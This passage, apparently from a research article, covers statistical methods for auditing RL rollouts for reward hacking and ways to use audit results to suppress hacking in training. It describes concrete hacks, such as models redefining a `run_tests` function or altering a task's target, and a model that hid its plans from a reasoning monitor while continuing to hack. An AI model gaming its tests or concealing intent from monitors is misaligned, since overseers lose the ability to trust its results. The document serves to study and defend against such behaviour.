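*Empirical Bayes Rebiasing* (Ling, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that accepts some bias in return for shorter intervals. It uses many similar tasks to estimate how large the judge's bias usually is, then subtracts only part of each task's noisy bias estimate. A laboratory with dozens of training environments could try this, but the method treats the biases as draws from one distribution, so it might correct too little in an environment where the model has just found an exploit that the judge can't see.

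### Why choosing matters more than adjusting

The judge's verdicts can remove only the variance they explain. Because 94 of 100 flagged rollouts are correct, nearly all the uncertainty about the labels remains, and adjusting the average afterwards can't reduce it.

Neyman allocation raises flagged rollouts' share of the audits from 5% to 21%, which lowers the variance by 38%, compared with 3% from adjusting the estimate.

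Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, combine the two ideas. For each rollout, the laboratory needs a prediction *mᵢ* (here, the estimated probability that it is a hack) and an inclusion probability πᵢ. A program tosses a weighted coin to decide whether people read it, and ξᵢ is 1 if they do. The estimate is:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(m_i + (y_i-m_i)\frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}\right)$$

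Each rollout contributes its prediction. A rollout that people read also contributes the prediction's error, weighted up to represent the rollouts they didn't read. Since ξᵢ/πᵢ averages 1, the predictions cancel on average and the true labels remain, so the estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are poor. This requires πᵢ to be known and above zero for every rollout. The formula reduces to prediction-powered inference if all the inclusion probabilities are equal, and to ordinary inverse-probability weighting if all the predictions are zero.

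For a fixed batch, the variance is:

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i-m_i)^2\left(\frac{1}{\pi_i}-1\right)$$

A rollout adds a lot to this sum if its prediction is badly wrong and its chance of an audit, πᵢ, is small. The best rule makes πᵢ proportional to the typical error, which is the square root of the expected squared error. If the laboratory predicts 6% for flagged rollouts and 0.21% for the others, the typical errors are 0.237 and 0.046. The rule then gives the Neyman allocation again, with 129 audits of flagged rollouts and 471 of unflagged ones.

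| Method, with 600 human labels | Standard error | Variance compared with a random audit |
|---|---|---|
| Random audit, judge ignored | 0.29 points | 1 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 1.6 points | 30 |
| Prediction-powered, full weight | 0.88 points | 9.4 |
| Prediction-powered, best weight | 0.28 points | 0.97 |
| Active inference, best rule | 0.23 points | 0.62 |

The predictions have to be sensible probabilities. If the laboratory instead uses the raw verdict and predicts 1 for every flagged rollout, 94% of those predictions are wrong. Even the best rule then has more than 1.5 times the variance of a random audit.

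The choice of uncertainty measure also matters. For yes-or-no labels, Zrnic and Candès suggest sampling in proportion to 2 × min(*m*, 1 − *m*), which is highest when the prediction is close to 50%. When hacks are rare, this is twice the probability of a hack. In the running example, this rule assigns 360 audits to flagged rollouts and 240 to unflagged ones, and the standard error is 0.29 points, the same as for a random audit. If auditors sample each stratum at a rate proportional to its hacked share, the variance is always *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, because the gain among the riskier rollouts exactly offsets the loss among the safer ones. The audit would still find about 22 hacks, compared with three in a random audit, so a laboratory might well choose it for that reason.

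Zrnic and Candès tested active inference on opinion surveys, census records and protein data, and report that in some experiments it saved over 80% of the labels classical methods needed. The best rule in the running example saves 38%. The intervals from active inference also rely on a large-sample approximation, which is doubtful when auditors expect to find only a handful of hacks.

### When the uncertainty scores are poor

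Active inference can do much worse than a random audit if the predictor is confident and wrong. Suppose an overconfident judge leads the laboratory to use 562 of its 600 audits on flagged rollouts and only 38 on the rest. The standard error is then 0.71 points, because each unflagged hack the audit finds again counts as 1,000.

Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, protect against this by mixing the active rule with uniform sampling. They recommend a geometric mixture:

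$$\pi_i^{(\rho)} \propto \pi_i^{\,1-\rho}\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\rho}$$

At ρ = 0 this is the active rule, and at ρ = 1 every rollout has the same chance. The procedure has four steps:

1. People label an initial set of items, which counts towards the budget.
2. A model learns from these labels how large the prediction's error tends to be for each kind of item.
3. The researchers choose the ρ that gives the lowest estimated variance in the worst case, allowing the error estimates to be wrong by up to a set amount.
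4. People label the remaining items, sampled according to the mixture.

One test used 7,000 artificial data points and a budget of 1,400 labels. The true errors were about 1 in one region and 2 in the other. The uncertainty scores were 0.5 and 2.5, which ranked the regions correctly but exaggerated the difference. The table gives the effective sample size, which is the number of uniformly sampled labels that would give an equally precise estimate.

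| Sampling | Effective sample size | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1,400 | – |
| Active | 1,213 | −13.3% |
| Robust | 1,491 | +6.5% |
| Robust, allowing for errors only in the region with underestimated errors | 1,495 | +6.8% |

Robust sampling thus turned a loss of 187 labels into a gain of 91. On real data, including a post-election survey and texts annotated by GPT-4o, the method was essentially never worse than uniform or active sampling. Active sampling often gave wide intervals on the annotated texts because the model's stated confidence was too high and some texts had almost no chance of selection.

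Mixing also corrects the uncertainty measure discussed above. A geometric mixture with ρ = 0.5 takes the square root of the probabilities, which changes the allocation from 360 flagged and 240 unflagged audits to 132 and 468, almost exactly the best split.

Rare hacks make the second step difficult. An initial random sample of 100 rollouts has only a 39% chance of containing a hack, so it provides almost no evidence of where the judge errs. The guarantee that robust sampling is never worse than uniform sampling also holds only for large samples. A laboratory can get much of the protection by fixing the mixture in advance. If it gives half of its budget to the overconfident judge's rule and half to uniform random audits, the split becomes 296 and 304, and the standard error falls from 0.71 to 0.26 points. However bad the judge's scores are, the variance of this design is at most double that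 of uniform sampling with the same predictions.

### What changes when errors are common

Choi and colleagues tested an automatic score both for choosing what people audit and for replacing most of their labels. In their simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, proportional allocation of 200 labels gave a typical error of 2.46 percentage points, compared with 4.56 for an equal split. Neyman allocation lowered the error only slightly further, to 2.41.

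Compared with a random sample, proportional allocation, which uses confidence only to balance the sample, cut the variance by about a fifth, and Neyman allocation cut it by about a quarter. Most of the gain therefore came from proportional allocation, whereas in the running example most of it comes from Neyman allocation. When a fifth of the answers are wrong, confidence explains a fair part of the difference between right and wrong answers, and the labels vary by similar amounts in the strata that contain most of the answers. When one rollout in 200 is a hack, the judge explains 3% of the variance, and the strata's standard deviations differ by a factor of five. Sampling in proportion to stratum size is sound advice for a benchmark with many errors, but in an audit for rare hacks it would give up most of the variance reduction that the judge makes possible.

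For the other use, each of eight models judged the answers of the other seven, which gives 56 pairings and 413,562 verdicts on MMLU-Pro. Choi and colleagues asked how many human labels a random audit would need for each label that the Rogan-Gladen correction needs at the same precision. In the notation used here, this efficiency ratio is:

$$\eta = \frac{p(1-p)(t-u)^2}{\left[p\sqrt{t(1-t)}+(1-p)\sqrt{u(1-u)}\right]^2}$$

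The judge saves labels if the ratio is above 1, which was true of only six of the 56 pairings on MMLU-Pro and none on MMMU-Pro, the benchmark with images. The best pairing was GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B, with 89% of verdicts correct and a ratio of 1.45. Claude Sonnet 5 gave correct verdicts on 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but its ratio was 0.25, so using it would take four times as many human labels as a random audit. Its accuracy was only slightly higher than the roughly 80.5% that a judge would have achieved by accepting every answer.

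Because the judge's computing costs money, even the six successful pairings save money only if human labels cost more than a break-even price, which ranged from about $0.09 to $21.55 per label.

The comparison favors the judge by assuming that the laboratory can choose how many right and wrong outputs to label, though nobody knows which are which until people have read them. But it also puts the judge at a disadvantage by testing only the older Rogan-Gladen correction. Prediction-powered inference with a well-chosen weight would rarely do worse than a random audit, since it can give a useless judge a weight of zero. The result of six in 56 is therefore a good reason to avoid the Rogan-Gladen correction, but much weaker evidence that judges can't help.

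The correction does worse on rare hacks than these figures suggest. For small *p*, the ratio falls roughly in proportion to *p*, and in the running example it is 0.033. To break even with the same capture of 60%, the judge could flag at most about 64 of the 39,800 correct rollouts, but it flags 1,880.

### Failures of a few in 100,000

When failures are rarer still, a random audit of any practical size will usually find none, leaving no human-measured error to combine with a judge's verdicts. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) estimates such rates by sampling failures from related models that produce them more often, then calculating how common they are in the model of interest. Most of the sampling needs no labels. In experiments on short expressions and on code that executable tests could check, its estimates tracked direct counts down to a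 few failures in 100,000. Direct sampling with the same number of labels found no failures for most of the models and tasks.

The importance-sampling versions had the same problem EleutherAI had when it supplied openings to its models. When the related models rarely produced the target model's kinds of failure, the estimates fell far below the true count, or far above it if one rare failure turned up and dominated the estimate. The researchers could see this only because they had direct counts for comparison, which a laboratory using human readers to audit a rare hack won't have.

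## Feeding audit results back into training

An audit can also change what the model learns. If an auditor confirms a hack before the model updates, the laboratory can lower that rollout's reward, so that training discourages the hack instead of reinforcing it. A correct rollout keeps its reward, so its label has no effect on the update. The best audits for training therefore differ from the best audits for estimation. In the running example, getting the most precise estimate of the hacked share from 600 audits means using 471 of them on unflagged rollouts, which uncovers about one hack. The other 470 or so labels improve the estimate but don't affect training.

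### How strongly training reinforces a hack

The value of catching a hack also depends on how many other rollouts for the same prompt the verifier accepted. Suppose it accepts *k* of the *K* rollouts in a group, with reward *a* for accepted rollouts and *b* for rejected ones. The mean reward is *b* + (*a* − *b*)*k*/*K*, so an accepted rollout exceeds it by (*a* − *b*)(*K* − *k*)/*K*. The standard deviation of the rewards, using the *K* − 1 version that Li and colleagues use, is:

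$$(a-b)\sqrt{\frac{k(K-k)}{K(K-1)}}$$

Dividing the excess by the standard deviation gives the advantage of every accepted rollout in the group, including any hacks:

$$A = \sqrt{\frac{(K-1)(K-k)}{Kk}}$$

The rewards *a* and *b* cancel out. The table shows the result for groups of 16. (The figure for a lone accepted rollout was 3.9 in the first section because the formula there divides by *K*.)

| Accepted rollouts in the group | Advantage of each | Total over the accepted rollouts |
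|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 1.68 | 6.71 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 7.75 |
| 12 | 0.56 | 6.71 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 |

If all the accepted rollouts are hacks, a group with eight accepted rollouts pushes the model towards hacking about twice as hard as a group with one. Auditors need eight labels to correct the first group but only one to correct the second, so each label does almost four times as much good in the second group.

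An estimate of the hacked share weights all hacks equally, but in training, a hack that is the only accepted rollout in its group has nearly seven times the weight of a hack that is one of 12 accepted rollouts.

### What reward to give a caught hack

If every accepted rollout in the group is a hack, giving caught hacks the same reward as failures stops training from reinforcing them but doesn't discourage them. All 16 rewards are then equal, so every advantage is zero.

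Li and colleagues instead give a caught hack a "reflected penalty", a reward of 2*b* − *a*, where *a* is the reward for an accepted rollout and *b* is the reward for a failure. This is as far below *b* as *a* is above it, so if *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, the caught hack gets −1. If the only accepted rollouts in a group are hacks and auditors catch them all, the penalty flips the sign of every advantage without changing its size.

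The table shows the advantage of a hack under different rewards in two groups of 16, assuming auditors catch every hack in the group.

| Reward for a caught hack | 4 hacks, 12 failures | 4 hacks, 4 correct, 8 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no correction) | +1.68 | +0.97 |
| 0.25 | +1.68 | −0.15 |
| 0 (same as a failure) | 0 | −0.56 |
| −1 (reflected penalty) | −1.68 | −1.37 |

In the group without correct rollouts, cutting the reward for hacks from 1 to 0.25 does not change the advantages, because the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor. For the same reason, any reward below that of a failure reverses the advantages in this group. In the mixed group, even a partial discount gives hacks a lower advantage than correct solutions.

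This may explain why partial discounts worked for Khalifa and colleagues. In their Countdown-Code environment, a model can rewrite its own test. They took the model that had learned to hack most readily there and reduced its reward for hacks by 25, 50 or 75%. Hacking fell below 20% of rollouts, larger discounts worked better, and the share of correct solutions kept rising. But they discounted every hack, which a laboratory with a limited number of audits can't do.

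### Auditing the groups with the fewest accepted rollouts

Li and colleagues tested how to use a limited number of labels, with a strong verifier in place of human auditors. At each training step, they audited whole groups, starting with those that had the fewest accepted rollouts, until they had checked a set fraction of the accepted rollouts. If the next group was too big for the remaining budget, they audited it with a probability that kept the expected number of labels on target.

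They used two environments:

- **LeetCode** consists of programming problems. The grader runs a function called `run_tests`, and a hack defines its own version of this function to hide a wrong solution. The strong verifier runs the real tests. The model was Qwen3-4B, with 16 prompts and 16 rollouts per prompt at each step.
- **Countdown-Code** was adapted from the work of Khalifa's group. The usual hack replaces the target number with one that the model can reach. The strong verifier checks the expression against the original numbers and target. The model was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with 32 prompts and eight rollouts per prompt.

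Training started from checkpoints where about a quarter of all rollouts were already hacks, and continued for 40 steps. The table shows the results for LeetCode with the reflected penalty and a budget of 33% of the accepted rollouts. Ranges cover three runs with different random seeds.

| What the strong verifier checked | Hacks in the last ten steps (share of all rollouts) | Labels used |
|---|---|---|
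| Nothing (one run) | 53.4% | 0 |
| Single rollouts at random | 45.6% to 55.8% | about 2,650 |
| Whole groups in random order | 36.3% to 51.7% | 2,451 to 2,714 |
| Whole groups, fewest accepted first | 0% to 0.16% | 1,314 to 1,385 |

Auditing the groups with the fewest accepted rollouts removed nearly all hacking within about ten steps. It also used half as many labels as auditing groups at random, because the budget was a fraction of the accepted rollouts, and fewer rollouts were accepted once hacking stopped. On new problems, the models hacked in at most 0.3% of their answers, compared with 49 to 62% after random group audits. The proportion of correct answers was about the same.

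The order matters partly because it finds more hacks. In the first five steps, 55 to 63% of the labels caught a hack, compared with 44 to 46% when groups were audited in random order. The difference is modest, but catching a hack in a group with few accepted rollouts also reverses a larger advantage.

In Countdown-Code, one run with random group audits also failed, and hacks made up 50% of rollouts in the last ten steps. The share was 0.08% when the groups with the fewest accepted rollouts were audited first.

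### When targeting fails

The penalty mattered as much as the audit order. In one LeetCode comparison, the strong verifier checked the eight groups with the fewest accepted rollouts at every step. With the reflected penalty, hacking fell to 0.04%. When a caught hack got the reward of a failure instead, hacking ended at 46%, slightly worse than the 42% from checking eight random groups. This milder correction only cancelled the reinforcement of hacks in the groups that were checked, while training continued to reinforce hacks in the others. As hacking spread, over 80% of hacks were in groups with at least 12 accepted rollouts, which these audits rarely reached.

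The budget also has to be large enough. At 20% of accepted rollouts, hacking stayed below 0.3% in both runs. At 10% it ended at 40 and 45%. Li and colleagues tried two ways to rescue the smaller budget:

- Multiplying the correction to the audited groups' advantages by about three reduced hacking to 0.04%, in a single run.
- Lowering the reward for a caught hack from −2.5 to −11.5 worked only temporarily. Hacking fell to 2% by about step 18 but climbed back to 10% by the end. When training continued with a fresh optimizer, it reached 45% within ten steps.

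A laboratory that stopped checking at step 20 of that last run would have concluded that the problem was nearly solved.

Hacking is also harder to remove when audits start late. In a trial that began at step 120 of the unaudited run instead of step 80, hacking remained at 31% with an audit budget of 20%.

To predict whether an audit plan would work, the researchers added up the advantages of all the hacks at the starting checkpoint, after the plan's expected corrections. If the sum was negative, they predicted that hacking would nearly disappear. The prediction was right for 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 where they recorded it in advance. They haven't compared this method with a simpler one, and the size of the sum was a poor guide to how much hacking would remain. In the trial from step 120, a more flexible audit rule made the sum more negative but left hacking at 48%, worse than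 the 31% above.

Even the order in which to audit groups depends on where the hacks are. Li and colleagues prove that auditing the groups with the fewest accepted rollouts first minimises this sum among rules that audit whole groups, choose them only by their number of accepted rollouts and use a fixed penalty. The proof assumes that a label's value doesn't rise with the number of accepted rollouts. If a group's accepted rollouts are either all hacks or all correct, a label's value is proportional to the advantage multiplied by the probability that they are hacks.

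That condition fails in the running example, where every affected prompt has eight hacks and therefore at least eight accepted rollouts. Auditors who started with the prompts that had the fewest accepted rollouts would read every prompt with seven or fewer before finding a hack. The model judge's flags are a better guide here. A flagged rollout in a group with eight accepted has a 6% chance of being a hack and an advantage of 0.97, for a product of 0.058. An unflagged rollout that is the only one accepted in its group has a 0.21% chance and an advantage of 3.75, for a product of 0.008. If a laboratory has a reasonable judge, ranking rollouts by this product looks more sensible than ranking them only by the number accepted in their group, though it needs testing in real training.

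### Why unbiased corrections can cost accuracy

Auditing the same kind of group every time gives a biased picture of what a full audit would do. A laboratory could avoid this by choosing audits at random and enlarging each correction to stand in for the hacks nobody checked, as Horvitz-Thompson weighting does for an estimate. If auditors check each accepted rollout with probability π, and a caught hack should get reward *c*, the enlarged version gives it:

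$$a + \frac{c-a}{\pi}$$

In Countdown-Code, an accepted rollout earns 1.2 and a failed one earns 0.2, so the reflected penalty is −0.8. With 28% of accepted rollouts audited, a caught hack gets −5.94 instead. An uncaught hack keeps its 1.2, and the average reward for hacks is −0.8, the same as in a full audit.

In an October 2026 blog post, Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman proposed a related method, which Li and colleagues describe and test. The method audits whole groups at random and corrects the advantages after normalisation. For each audited group, it calculates how much a full audit would change the advantages and divides that change by the probability of auditing the group.

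Both methods reduced hacking almost as much as auditing the groups with the fewest accepted rollouts did, but the resulting models solved fewer new problems. In the table, the hacking and label figures come from one run of each method. The accuracy figures compare runs with the same random seed and cover three runs except where noted.

| Method in Countdown-Code | Hacks in the last ten steps | Labels | Accuracy on new problems, compared with fewest first |
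|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest accepted first | 0.08% | 1,403 | – |
| Full audit | 0.12% | 5,089 | 2.2 points lower to 2.1 higher |
| Enlarged penalty on single rollouts | 0.82% | 1,341 | 6.1 to 11.8 points lower |
| Enlarged correction to random groups | 2.19% | 1,429 | 8.0 to 11.5 points lower |
| Same correction, mostly to groups with few accepted rollouts | 0.27% | 1,498 | 1.2 points lower (one run) |

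The damage from the enlarged corrections seems to come from randomness, not from their average update. They are designed to give the same average update as a full audit, and the full audit gave about the same accuracy as auditing the groups with the fewest accepted rollouts.

In a Countdown-Code group with four hacks and four failures, each hack has an advantage of +0.94 without an audit and −0.94 with one. When a random 28% of groups get the enlarged correction, hacks in those groups have an advantage of −5.75 and hacks in the other 72% keep +0.94. The average is still about −0.94, as it would be if every group were audited, but individual updates vary widely.

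Changing which groups got the enlarged correction recovered most of the lost accuracy, as the last row shows. However, that run benefited from another 5,250 labels, which the researchers had used to choose the audit probabilities. In LeetCode, the enlarged group correction caused no detectable loss of accuracy, but accuracy there barely changed even when hacking was widespread.

Sakib and colleagues recommend auditing groups with more accepted rollouts, the opposite of what Li and colleagues do. Sakib and colleagues studied fixed outputs from coding agents and wanted a low-variance estimate of the training signal that the full tests would give. They didn't train a model, so their results don't show how the choice would affect hacking. When Li and colleagues chose audit probabilities to reduce the variance in Countdown-Code, the probabilities fell as the number of accepted rollouts rose, so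 reducing variance doesn't always require auditing groups with many accepted rollouts more often.

### How normalisation breaks the correction for single rollouts

The enlarged penalty on single rollouts matches a full audit on average only if training subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. The usual formula includes this division, so a very large penalty inflates the standard deviation and is then divided by it. The experiment above left out the division for this reason.

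Take the same group of four hacks and four failures, and suppose that the audit catches one hack and gives it −5.94. The normalised advantages are:

- −2.42 for the caught hack
- +0.59 for each of the three uncaught hacks
- +0.17 for each failure.

When advantages are normalised within a group of eight, none can fall below −2.47, however large the penalty. The penalty for a caught hack therefore can't offset the rewards for uncaught ones, and training still favours uncaught hacks over honest failures. In a run with this normalisation, hacking levelled off at 19%, compared with 0.8% without it.

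Ordinary penalties on single rollouts have a milder form of the same problem. Suppose all eight accepted rollouts for a prompt in the running example are hacks, and auditors catch one and give it −1. Its advantage falls from +0.97 to −2.22, but the advantages of the other seven rise slightly, from +0.97 to +1.01. Auditing whole groups avoids this, but with a penalty of −11.5 and 40% of accepted rollouts checked at random, auditing single rollouts reduced hacking far more than auditing whole groups.

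### Correcting the update instead of the reward

Moya and colleagues propose a method that changes the training update but not the rewards. Let *g* be the direction of parameter change that raises the acceptance rate fastest, which is the direction ordinary training follows. Let *h* be the direction that raises the probability of a hack fastest. A laboratory can estimate *h* from audit labels.

Simply moving against *h* can also make correct outputs less likely, because hacks and correct outputs often depend on the same parameters. The researchers therefore remove the part of *h* that points along *g* and move against the rest:

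$$h_\perp = h - \frac{g\cdot h}{\|g\|^2}\,g, \qquad \text{update direction} = g - \lambda h_\perp$$

In projected audit correction, *h*⊥ is at right angles to *g*, so the correction doesn't change how fast the acceptance rate rises at that moment. Accepted outputs are either correct or hacks, so if the verifier never rejects a correct output, any reduction in hacks from the correction comes with an equal increase in correct outputs.

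Hacks become less likely and correct outputs more likely if:

$$\lambda\,\|h_\perp\|^2 > g\cdot h$$

The left-hand side is the rate at which the correction reduces hacking, and the right-hand side is the rate at which ordinary training increases it. If *h* points almost the same way as *g*, little of *h* remains after the projection, and the correction needs a very large λ. That can happen when nearly all accepted outputs are hacks, so the method probably works better if auditing starts early.

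The guarantee assumes that audits cover every hack, but partial audits can be enough if the direction they give still opposes hacking overall. After ordinary training on the digit-replacement task from the first section, the verifier accepted 99.4% of outputs, but almost none of those were correct. With the correction, 97.2% of outputs were correct when audits covered every accepted output, and 95.2% when they covered a random quarter of them.

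That model had only half a billion parameters, and the method did much worse when Li and colleagues tried it in Countdown-Code. The original version ruined the model within one step. With an adapted version, hacking rose to 65% of rollouts, and without the projection, it still ended at 15%. They point out that the method keeps the full reward for every hack, so each ordinary update continues to reinforce hacking. Their test isn't decisive, because the adaptation loses the original guarantee and they ran it only once. But there is now better evidence for the reflected penalty.

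### Choosing labels by how much they would change the advantages

A more direct approach is to ask how much the advantages would change if the laboratory knew the truth. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used this idea to train models on maths problems without an answer key. The model answers each problem several times, and the most common answer is treated as correct. Training on these guesses alone eventually collapses, because the model keeps reinforcing its own mistakes. The researchers could therefore obtain the true answer for 20% of the problems and had to choose which ones.

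Their measure is the corrective advantage gap:

$$\text{gap} = \|A_{\text{true}} - A_{\text{guess}}\|$$

This is the distance between the list of advantages under the true answer and the list under the guess. If the guess is right, the distance is zero and the label doesn't change the advantages.

Applying the measure to a verifier gives another reason to prefer groups with few accepted rollouts. Suppose that every accepted rollout in a group of 16 is a hack, and that a caught hack gets the reward of a failure. The true advantages are then all zero, and the gap is √15, or 3.87, whether the group contains one hack or 12. Unlike in maths, where one true answer is enough to label the whole group, a code audit needs a separate label for each accepted rollout. Correcting the group with one hack therefore takes one label instead of 12.

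Nobody can calculate the gap before seeing the truth, so the researchers' method, CARE, predicts it in two stages:

1. A small classifier estimates how likely the most common answer is to be right, based on the model's internal activations, the length of its answers and how much they agree. CARE trains on the most reliable guesses without buying a label.
2. For the remaining problems, another classifier predicts the gap. CARE buys true answers for those with the largest predicted gaps and leaves the others out of training.

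Both classifiers learn from the labels bought so far. The table gives average scores on six maths benchmarks.

| Training labels | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| True answers for every problem | 41.1 | 44.6 |
| CARE, 20% true answers | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| 20% chosen by the actual gap, guesses for the rest | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| 20% chosen at random, guesses for the rest | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| Guesses only | 32.0 | 36.5 |

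CARE did better than choosing by the actual gap, which requires knowing the true answers in advance. This is probably because CARE also discards doubtful problems, while the other methods train on every guess. Training with a random 20% of the true answers was hardly better than training with none.

It's unclear how well this would work for hacks. A wrong majority answer often comes with disagreement among the model's answers, but a hack that the model has learned well may appear in every rollout. Li and colleagues didn't test the full CARE method in Countdown-Code, but they did try choosing groups by the actual gap. This suppressed hacking with 648 labels instead of 1,403, which suggests that a good predictor could halve the number of labels needed. Leaving every unaudited group out of training also stopped the hacking, but the model's answers grew so long that 34% of those on new problems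 reached the length limit or otherwise gave no result.

### From automatic checks to human auditors

All these experiments used automatic checks or answer keys that the researchers treated as reliable. The models had at most eight billion parameters, and the hacking experiments by Li's group covered only 40 steps. The group hasn't tested whether hacking returns later or whether its method works when the strong verifier makes mistakes.

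Human auditors would also struggle to keep up. The LeetCode runs needed about 34 labels per step, even with the order that required the fewest. At ten minutes per label, that is nearly six hours of reading per step, or about 225 hours over the 40 steps of a training run that took two hours. In the running example, auditing a third of the accepted rollouts would take over 13,000 audits, while the 600 audits assumed in earlier sections cover only 1.5% of accepted rollouts.

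Hacks are also rarer in the running example, at 0.2% of all rollouts instead of a quarter. Nobody has shown that a few hundred labels can stop hacking from growing while it is still this rare. Stopping it might take less correction, because training reinforces rare hacks less often, but most of the labeled rollouts would contain no hacks to correct.

False alarms become more harmful when they affect the reward. With the auditors' error rates used earlier, more than half of the hacks reported in a random audit are actually correct solutions, so penalising every reported hack would punish more correct work than hacking. The worst mistakes would occur in the groups with the fewest accepted rollouts, which are often the hardest problems. If the only correct solution among 16 attempts gets the reflected penalty, its advantage changes from +3.75 to −3.75, and training discourages what the laboratory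 wants the model to learn. A second check before any penalty takes effect is therefore well worth the time.

It is more practical to have people find and confirm one example of a hack, then write an automatic check for it. In Countdown-Code, for example, every hack either overrides the test or alters the numbers or target that define the problem. Khalifa and colleagues point out that comparing the files before and after would catch these hacks. The laboratory could then penalise them in every rollout without waiting for human labels at each step.

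People can also remove hacks from the example solutions used before reinforcement learning starts. When Khalifa's group did this, removing about 1.2% of the examples, hacking stayed near zero throughout the later training. About 78% of the final solutions were correct, the best result of any method they tried. The set of examples is fixed and needs only one audit, so slow checking is less of a problem.

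### When the model adapts to the audit

Once audits affect rewards, they also change the population that the next audit samples. The kinds of hacks that auditors catch become less common, while the kinds they miss keep being rewarded. This happens even if the model doesn't know about the audit or try to evade it.

The auditors described earlier always recognise a rewritten test but never a certain numerical bug. If 160 of the 200 hacks in the running example are rewritten tests and the other 40 are that bug, the auditors' sensitivity is 80%. If training then eliminates the rewritten tests, only the numerical bugs remain and sensitivity falls to zero. Every later audit will find no hacks, even if the bugs become more common.

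The same can happen to the model judge. If the laboratory penalises only flagged hacks, and training removes all 120 of them, the other 80 remain. The hacked share has then fallen only from 0.5% to 0.2%, but training looks completely successful because audits of flagged rollouts find no hacks. The judge's earlier capture rate of 60% is also out of date, because the judge now catches none of the remaining hacks.

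Baker and colleagues saw a version of this in the OpenAI experiment described earlier. When training penalised reasoning that a monitor flagged as suspicious, the model's reasoning stopped revealing its plans, but the model continued to hack. Moya and colleagues also warn that a direction that reduces hacking in the current model may stop working, or even increase hacking, as training changes the model.

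Auditors can easily miss adaptation if they record only whether each solution is correct. In LeetCode, a solution can pass the real tests and still define its own `run_tests`. The strong verifier counts it as correct, so it keeps its full reward and training continues to reinforce this behavior. In three runs where the strong verifier checked every accepted rollout and gave hacks the reward of a failure, between 2% and 43% of the final rollouts still replaced the test function.

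Replacing the test function does little visible harm on easy problems, where the solution is usually right anyway. After random group audits, models replaced it in over 90% of their answers to both the easiest and the hardest third of the problems, but only 2% of answers to the easiest third were hacks, compared with 32% for the hardest third. An audit of easy problems would have missed most of the danger, so auditors should record attempts to interfere with the tests as well as wrong answers.

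A laboratory can't use the audits that correct training to measure how well the correction works. When audits start with the groups that have the fewest accepted rollouts, groups with many accepted rollouts often have no chance of being audited, and weighting can't make up for that. In the LeetCode runs, more than half of the early labels identified hacks, but that fraction depends on which rollouts the strong verifier checked, so it doesn't measure the hacked share of the batch.

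The laboratory therefore needs a random sample of all accepted rollouts from each checkpoint, separate from the targeted audits. Auditing this sample shows how often the current model produces hacks that auditors can recognise, including those the targeted audits don't cover. It doesn't reveal hacks that the auditors can't recognise, so at least some of the sample should get a more thorough check than the one that sets the reward, by different auditors if possible. If the results of the more thorough check also start to change the reward, the model can adapt to that check too.
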